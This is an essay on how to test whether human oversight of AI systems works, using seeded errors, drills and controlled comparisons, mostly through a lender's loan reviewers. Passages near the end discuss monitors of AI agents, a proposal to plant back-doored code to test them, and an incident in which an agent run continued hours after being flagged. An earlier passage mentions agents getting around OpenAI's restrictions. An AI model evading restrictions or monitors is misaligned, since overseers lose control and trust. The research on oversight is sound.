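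Participants work in realistic conditions, perhaps with noise and interruptions. They receive the training that real users would get, then wait before the test so that they can forget some of it. The test covers every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm, including rare ones such as responding to an alarm for a blocked tube.

The test has no fixed pass rate. The manufacturer has to examine each serious mistake and near miss, ask the participant what happened, and decide whether a better design would reduce the risk. If the manufacturer later changes part of the design that affects these tasks, it may have to test that part again. The test doesn't cover staff turnover, since the hospital has to train new nurses.

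Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a share p of users would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one participant makes it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

The chance that such a test reveals a mistake is 96% if one user in five would make it, but only 14% if one in a hundred would. A similar test of the head-CT program could show that radiologists misunderstand its probability scores, but not how often they would miss a rare error after the program had worked reliably for months.

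The effect of human-factors testing on patients is also hard to measure. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009 and then asked manufacturers for more evidence, including on how people use the pumps. But hospitals don't report every mistake, and faulty software and broken parts caused some of the harm, so a later fall in reports wouldn't show that the testing was responsible.

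### Trading firms and banks

EU rules on algorithmic trading address failures like Knight Capital's runaway router. A firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must always have access to the shutdown control or be able to reach someone who does.

Each year, the firm assesses its own trading systems and controls. This includes a stress test at twice the message volume and twice the trading volume of its busiest period in the past six months. The risk department writes a report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior managers approve it. The firm must also test a new algorithm before using it and repeat the tests after a substantial update.

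These rules require more thorough testing of machinery than of people. Firms must have enough skilled staff, but the rules don't specify how quickly a trader must recognise a fault and press the button. A self-assessment can also become a list of controls, as Knight's did, which is weak evidence that the people on duty would use them in time.

Simulated attacks on banks come closer to testing the whole organisation. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select major financial firms for "threat-led penetration testing". Testers study who might attack the firm and how, then spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into its live systems. A small control team at the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not.

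The defenders therefore have to notice the intrusion, understand it and respond during their normal work. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses. A bank may replace many staff and systems in the three years between these tests, so it also has to run simpler tests of its critical systems every year. The detailed results are confidential, which protects the bank but leaves little public evidence on whether repeated tests make banks respond better.

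### How much of this would work for AI?

These tests depend on somebody knowing the right response. The tester knows that the bag contains a weapon, and the simulator's operator knows which pipe is leaking. Experts can usually agree on whether a head scan shows a bleed, so a hospital could test its radiologists similarly. But a bank may be unable to tell whether its ranking program should have put a job applicant third or fourth. It could still stage an obvious fault, such as making the program ignore the last page of every CV. However, recruiters who caught that might miss a subtly unfair shortlist.

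A test can include a failure that isn't obvious to the person taking it. In the NRC's leak example, the test's designers know the cause but the crew sees only ambiguous signs. A bank could likewise give its safety team several months of figures from a credit model it had deliberately made worse, and record how long the team took to suspect the model.

Unknown types of failure are a bigger obstacle. Engineers can list many of the ways a pump or valve might fail, although unexpected combinations still occur. A fixed set of test cases would probably not have included the ways AI agents got around OpenAI's restrictions in 2026. The simulated attacks on banks are a better model because the attackers can change their approach when one fails.

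AI systems also change faster than reactors. Suppose an overseer reviews 50 outputs a day and 2.9% of them are seeded errors, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Testing the overseer on 100 seeded errors would take about 70 working days. If the provider replaced the model every two months, the overseer would see only about 60 before the next replacement. Some results might remain useful, but the new model could make different mistakes. Retesting only the tasks that an update affects, as the NRC allows, would help if the provider could identify them.

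The nuclear industry's approach to fading skills should carry over more easily. Minimum hours on shift keep operators familiar with the plant, but uneventful shifts give them no practice with emergencies, so they also need the simulator. Similarly, approving good AI outputs is unlikely to prepare an overseer for a bad one. A hospital could require each radiologist to read a minimum number of scans without the AI program, and bar anyone who fails a test from overseeing it until they have retrained.

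Cost limits how widely organisations could copy these regimes. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, and an accident at one could be catastrophic, so an expensive simulator is easy to justify. A small company that uses AI to shortlist a few dozen applicants a year can't afford anything comparable, and it would need years to collect enough results on its one recruiter. The AI provider could run a shared test with representative users, as device manufacturers do. But testing 15 well-rested recruiters wouldn't show how that company's recruiter performs with 200 applications to read before a deadline.

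## What test would show that human oversight works?

A company can use a checklist or a test of its overseers to support a claim that its oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe these as the two extremes. Ineffective oversight can pass a checklist, and adding items wouldn't fix this, because an auditor could always ask more about skills, shift lengths and screens. If a company has no concrete standard that it could fail, it can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

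A European standard on human oversight may eventually help. The draft, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a lender that buys its system from a provider would probably still have to work out how to test its own reviewers.

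### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose such a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each one, and five reviewers check the recommendations before the lender writes to the applicants. The system is wrong on 3% of applications, or 300 a month. The table ranks the evidence the lender might collect about its reviewers, from weakest to strongest.

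| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Who may overrule the system | Whether anyone does |
| Training record | Reviewers attended a course and perhaps passed a test | Whether they use what they learned with 95 applications to check that day |
| Log | Who opened which application, for how long, and what they decided | Whether the decision was right |
| Override rate | How often reviewers disagree with the system | How many of the 300 errors they catch |
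| Drill | How long staff take to notice a staged fault, stop the system and carry on without it | Whether they catch isolated errors on an ordinary day |
| Seeded-error test | The hit rate and, with known correct cases added, the false-alarm rate | How reviewers handle errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Controlled comparison | Whether the review, or a measure such as a course, changed the results | Whether the result would hold at another lender or with the next model |

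The right evidence also depends on the goal of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals: handover, error detection and synergy. The lender needs a drill to test handover and seeded errors to test error detection. To show synergy, it has to compare how well its reviewers and the system perform together against how well each performs alone.

Logs could be more useful if they recorded what the reviewer could see and do at the moment of decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably prove that the override happened. It may be unable to show what was on the screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation or whether the clinician could still have changed the outcome. One contributor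 replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and can't be recovered later. The contributors offer opinions rather than data, but the lender could cheaply save each screen as the reviewer saw it. An auditor could then check whether a missed error had been visible.

The override rate is enough on its own when it is zero and the machine is known to make errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that builds and defends software, observes that an operator who never overrides such a machine is not reviewing. If the lender's reviewers approve all 10,000 recommendations in a month, and 300 of them are wrong, the lender needs no further test to know that they aren't reviewing.

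### Planting errors among real applications

For a seeded-error test, the lender prepares 60 invented applications with wrong recommendations and slips them into the reviewers' queue over a month. This raises the share of errors only from 3% to about 3.6%. A test in which half the cases were wrong would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

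The reviewers catch 45 of the 60, a hit rate of 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 84%, so a rise to 80% next month would not be good evidence of improvement. Results for individual reviewers are even less precise. A reviewer who caught 9 of 12 seeded errors also has a hit rate of 75%, but with an interval from 47% to 91%. The lender can use the test to judge its oversight arrangements, but shouldn't discipline anyone based on 12 cases.

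A perfect score would leave some doubt too. If reviewers miss a share m of errors, the chance that they miss none in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately

m = 3/n

Even if all 60 seeded errors are caught, the miss rate could therefore still be about 5%, or 15 missed errors a month. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the lender would need about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

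The seeded errors also have to resemble the ones the system makes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people notice when face recognition software has wrongly matched two faces. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect. Detection also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate. A lender that plants crude mistakes, such as an income of zero for a surgeon, will learn little about whether its reviewers catch subtler ones. It would do better to copy errors found through complaints and audits.

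Reviewers can have a good average hit rate and still miss most errors of one kind. If 40 of the 60 errors are misread incomes and 20 are overlooked debts, reviewers might catch 38 of the first kind but only 7 of the second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends reporting results separately for each kind of fault, with confidence intervals, and measuring again after every change of model. A better model may leave only the errors that are harder to catch, so the hit rate could fall after an upgrade even if the reviewers are as good as before.

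The test also needs correct cases. Suppose specialists re-examine 400 ordinary recommendations that were right and find that reviewers rejected 16 of them, a false-alarm rate of 4%. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly reject 388 of the month's 9,700 correct recommendations, while catching 225 real errors. Nearly two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

### From a flag to a changed decision

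Catching an error helps the applicant only if the reviewer works out what is wrong, a supervisor approves the change, and the change reaches the system before the letter goes out. Suppose these steps succeed 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, with each figure counting only the cases that got through the step before. The share of errors the lender stops is then

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.486

or about 49%. The lender stops 146 of the month's 300 errors, and 154 reach applicants. The uncertainty in the hit rate alone means that the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 55%.

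Even if reviewers caught every error, the share would rise to only 65%. Getting supervisors to approve every justified change would alone raise it to 61%, slightly more than the 58% from raising the reviewers' hit rate alone to 90%. A seeded-error test that ends when the reviewer clicks "reject" can't measure the effect of supervisors' decisions, so the lender should follow each seeded case until just before the letter would go out.

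*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in America's food-aid programme, also treats detection and correction as separate probabilities. When staff review only the cases the AI flags, 21 jurisdictions reach their error target if either probability is 100% and the other is 80%. If either falls to 60%, only 17 do. When staff also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, at least 24 reach the target in all these scenarios. The probabilities are assumptions, but the results show why counting detected errors doesn't make up for failing to correct them.

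Errors can also escape because no reviewer sees them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. Suppose the lender sent its reviewers only the 2,000 least certain recommendations, and these contained 180 of the 300 errors. Reviewers with a 75% hit rate would catch 135. After further losses in the later steps, the lender would stop just 29% of all errors. It therefore has to seed errors before the software selects what reviewers see.

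Testing human oversight matters most at companies with many AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 after automated filtering. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests such monitors for AI companies. It proposes planting flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers. Anthropic said it had not evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

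The lender's false alarms also take up staff time and can create new errors. Checking 10,000 recommendations for three minutes each takes 500 hours. If a supervisor spends 20 minutes on each of the 613 flags, that adds 204 hours. Suppose the supervisors wrongly uphold a quarter of the 388 false alarms, which creates 97 new errors. The month's total is then 251 wrong decisions, compared with the 300 that the AI would have made alone. The review has prevented a net 49 wrong decisions, at about 14 hours of staff time each.

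Even that gain is uncertain, because allowing for chance in both samples, the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 100 errors a month. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, since correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1. The lender would learn more by having specialists re-examine another 400 correct cases than by planting another 60 errors.

### Timing a stop and a fallback

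A drill tests what happens when the whole system goes wrong. On a day that staff don't know about, the lender feeds in a batch of invented applications that all trigger one fault, in which the system treats a missing payslip as zero income. Observers record six times:

- when the fault began
- when a person or a monitor first raised it
- when someone with the authority to stop the system began to look
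- when the system made its last recommendation
- when reviewers decided the first application by hand
- when the lender had a complete list of the affected applications

During a drill, someone should actually switch the system off, with live applications held safely in a queue. Staff who only describe what they would do won't discover practical problems, such as a shutdown password that only a colleague on holiday knows. The lender should also set a written time limit for each stage beforehand, and run some drills when a deputy is in charge.

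Timing each stage of the response separately shows where to look for improvements. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a better monitor would have made little difference. In several of the other incidents of 2026, however, the long delay came before anyone noticed.

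A fault can also produce more alerts than reviewers can handle. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. They would surely speed up in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but only a drill with a sudden surge of alerts can show by how much.

Working without the AI may be harder than stopping it. The lender receives about 480 applications each working day. If deciding one without the AI takes 25 minutes, five reviewers can handle 96 a day, and the backlog grows by more than 380 a day. ICO's *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests that organisations agree in advance how long they will use an alternative process while developers repair the system. It also suggests combining automated processing with manual checks. A three-day repair would leave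 more than 1,100 of the lender's applicants waiting, which might tempt managers to restart the system too early. The drill gives them a reason to arrange extra staff in advance.

### The missing experiment

Drills and seeded errors measure how good oversight is at one moment. They don't show whether a course, an audit or a newly appointed owner improved it. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned a compliance duty to real workplaces and then measured whether staff caught more AI failures.

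Researchers have done this for computer security. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. It then sent them ten kinds of simulated phishing email, fake messages that try to get people to click a harmful link. Whenever people clicked, those in the training groups saw a lesson and those in the control group saw only an error page.

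The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so many people can't have read much of the material. Staff also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had completed it recently were no less likely to click. The evidence on the yearly course is weaker, because the timing of the course wasn't random. Still, the hospital could have learned very little from course completion records about who would fall for a fake email.

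The experiment needed a control group because some fake emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Without one, the employer could have sent a hard-to-spot email in January and an easy-to-spot one in June, and mistaken the difference for the effect of training.

The lender could use this design if it belonged to a group of 12 similar lenders. Suppose the group wants to know whether it helps to appoint an owner for each system who gets monthly error figures and can suspend it. In the first month, no lender has such owners. Each month after that, two more lenders, drawn by lot, appoint them, until all 12 have done so. In the fourth month, six lenders have owners and six don't, so the group can compare them under the same economic conditions and with the same version of the model. It can also compare each lender with its own earlier results.

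Every lender would receive seeded errors from the same pool in random order, so that none got an easier test. The group would need about 250 seeded errors under each condition to distinguish a hit rate of 75% from one of 85%. It would need more than that because reviewers in the same office tend to make similar mistakes. Sixty errors per lender per month would provide about 2,500 under each condition. The group would also measure false alarms and the time from a flag to a corrected decision. It could stage one system-wide fault at each lender before the change and one after, but with only 24 drills it could detect only a large effect on response times.

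The group should change one thing at a time. If it introduced the owner, a new course and an outside audit together, it couldn't tell which had worked. It should also leave a few lenders without an owner for longer, so that it can compare them with the rest and see whether the effect fades.

A company can't leave some offices without a measure for comparison once the law requires it. The main EU duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, so companies have about a year to collect results from before the change. After that, they could still compare two lawful ways of complying, such as two training courses.

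The study needs two further comparisons to show whether oversight is worth having. To measure people alone, reviewers would decide a random share of applications without seeing the AI's recommendation. The lender can measure the AI alone from the recommendations already in the log, without letting it decide any applications. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* provides the statistical method. By randomly choosing when a person sees the AI's advice, researchers can compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and can even evaluate systems that the trial never used. In the bail trial, the team used this method to assess a large language model as a replacement for the judge and found that the model would have done worse.

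With loans, however, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The comparison is most reliable for seeded cases and for errors that can be confirmed from the paperwork.

### Proof before deployment

Green (2021) proposes requiring government agencies to produce such evidence before they use a system. The proposal follows from the review of 41 oversight policies that Crick cites. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it wanted to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. It could begin with cheap studies of ordinary volunteers, continue with the professionals who would do the job, and set out how it would monitor the system afterwards. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

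This reverses the usual burden of proof. Under most current rules, an agency may appoint an overseer and start using the system, and critics have to show later that the oversight failed. Green calls the alternative "institutional oversight" because the institution is accountable for its choice of system, instead of leaving one official to correct the system case by case.

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, made a similar proposal for the AI Act while lawmakers were still negotiating it. Providers would have had to test human oversight for every high-risk use as part of the Act's conformity assessment. The simplest test would compare results under human oversight with those that would have followed without human intervention. Walter describes Green as one of those who would abandon human oversight altogether, but Green would keep any form that experiments support.

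A test before deployment can underestimate how well staff will oversee a system, because laboratory volunteers may do worse than experienced staff with other sources of information, such as the Allegheny County call workers. It can also overestimate their performance, because new participants may do better than staff who have spent a year approving good recommendations. An agency should compare the proposed arrangement with the decisions its staff make now, because rejecting an imperfect system can leave people with something worse.

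The lender could carry out the experimental part of Green's proposal, though it has no public to vote on its software. Before the launch, its reviewers could work through old applications with the AI's recommendations, including some that the lender already knows are wrong. The test would take some staff time, but a poor result would harm no applicants.

### Cost, secrecy, harm and fairness

The lender could probably spare the time for testing. If each seeded application takes an hour to prepare and specialists need 20 minutes for each of the 400 correct cases, one test takes about 190 hours. Running it every quarter would add about 9% to the hours the lender already spends on review. A very small firm would need its provider or a trade association to run a shared test.

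Testing is harder with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most deployers can't afford to test agents' behaviour thoroughly over many steps, and that no test can list every sequence of actions in advance. A company can reduce what it has to test by limiting the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that an accountable person define which reversible actions a machine may take alone, and that people check a sample afterwards. Staff could then use seeded tests only for the actions they have to approve.

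Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, as airport screeners often did with local tests, which would inflate the hit rate. The lender can tell staff that tests take place without saying when, and afterwards ask them to guess which applications were fake. If they guess well, the hit rate is poor evidence of how well they review real applications.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects found later in AI-generated work, including how serious they were, how long they took to surface and what kind of human review the work had received. The lender could track complaints and defaults in the same way, as a second source of evidence. This record would contain only the errors that somebody eventually found, but reviewers can't prepare for it. If the seeded hit rate rises while serious defects in approved loans become more common, the lender should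 suspect that its test is misleading.

Planted errors could harm someone if nobody catches them, which is why AESIA keeps its forced-error mode out of live use. A lender can avoid that harm by inventing the applicant and having its software remove the case before any letter or money goes out. It must also keep fake cases from reaching credit agencies, its monthly statistics and the model's retraining data. Hospital staff could use old scans from closed cases. American clinical laboratories already process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. The ICO's guidance lists "mystery shopping", which means giving human reviewers deliberately misleading information, among its options for checking that review is meaningful.

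Fairness is the most serious difficulty because it has several definitions and, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note, no system can satisfy all of them at once. The lender can still plant violations of rules it has already adopted. For example, it could submit the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed, give one version a worse recommendation, and see whether anyone notices. One reviewer would seldom see both versions, so this mainly tests the staff who compare results across many cases.

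For less clear cases, the lender could ask five specialists to judge each one independently and score reviewers only where at least four agree. It should then publish the share of cases it left out. If that share is 30%, a hit rate of 75% applies only to the other 70%, and the excluded cases may include the decisions applicants most want to challenge. Giving applicants reasons they can read and an appeal to someone new offers some protection in those cases, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers catch errors.

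### When to redesign and when to stop

The lender should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. Otherwise, managers who have paid for the system will be tempted to call any figure acceptable. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting concrete failure thresholds for halting a release or returning to an earlier version. The lender might require the lower end of the interval for its hit rate to be at least 60%. Catching 45 of 60 seeded errors would pass, but catching 40 would fail because its interval starts at 54%.

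To decide whether to use the system, the lender needs to compare people working with the AI against people alone and the AI alone, as well as measure the hit rate. The table shows four possible results, assuming the samples are large enough to trust the differences and all errors are equally harmful.

| Wrong decisions per 10,000: AI alone | People alone | People with AI | What the lender should do |
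|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400 | 250 | Keep the arrangement and improve its weakest step |
| 300 | 400 | 295 | Redesign the review, which takes 700 hours a month and achieves almost nothing |
| 300 | 400 | 330 | Redesign the review at once, because it adds errors |
| 300 | 200 | 250 | Stop using the system, because people decide better without it |

A redesign has to address the step that failed. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their ability to identify the bias and their decisions. If the lender's reviewers spot errors but supervisors reject their corrections, giving the reviewers more training would waste money.

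Walter argues that nobody should rely on oversight that fails to prevent harm or makes decisions worse, and that the law should be able to limit or prohibit it. In the third row of the table, that would mean letting the AI decide alone. But the AI Act requires credit-scoring systems to be open to effective human oversight. A lender in the EU that can't repair its review would therefore have to stop using the system, even though the AI alone makes fewer errors than its staff. This is a drawback of the legal requirement, and some of the harm would fall on applicants.

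If a system acts before a competent person could finish checking, no comparison is needed to show that nobody can meaningfully approve each action. In that case, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would have the organisation either limit the system to actions that the organisation can undo in time or not automate the task. For example, a lender could let software freeze a suspicious payment for an hour, but not let it close a customer's account and send the debt to collectors overnight.
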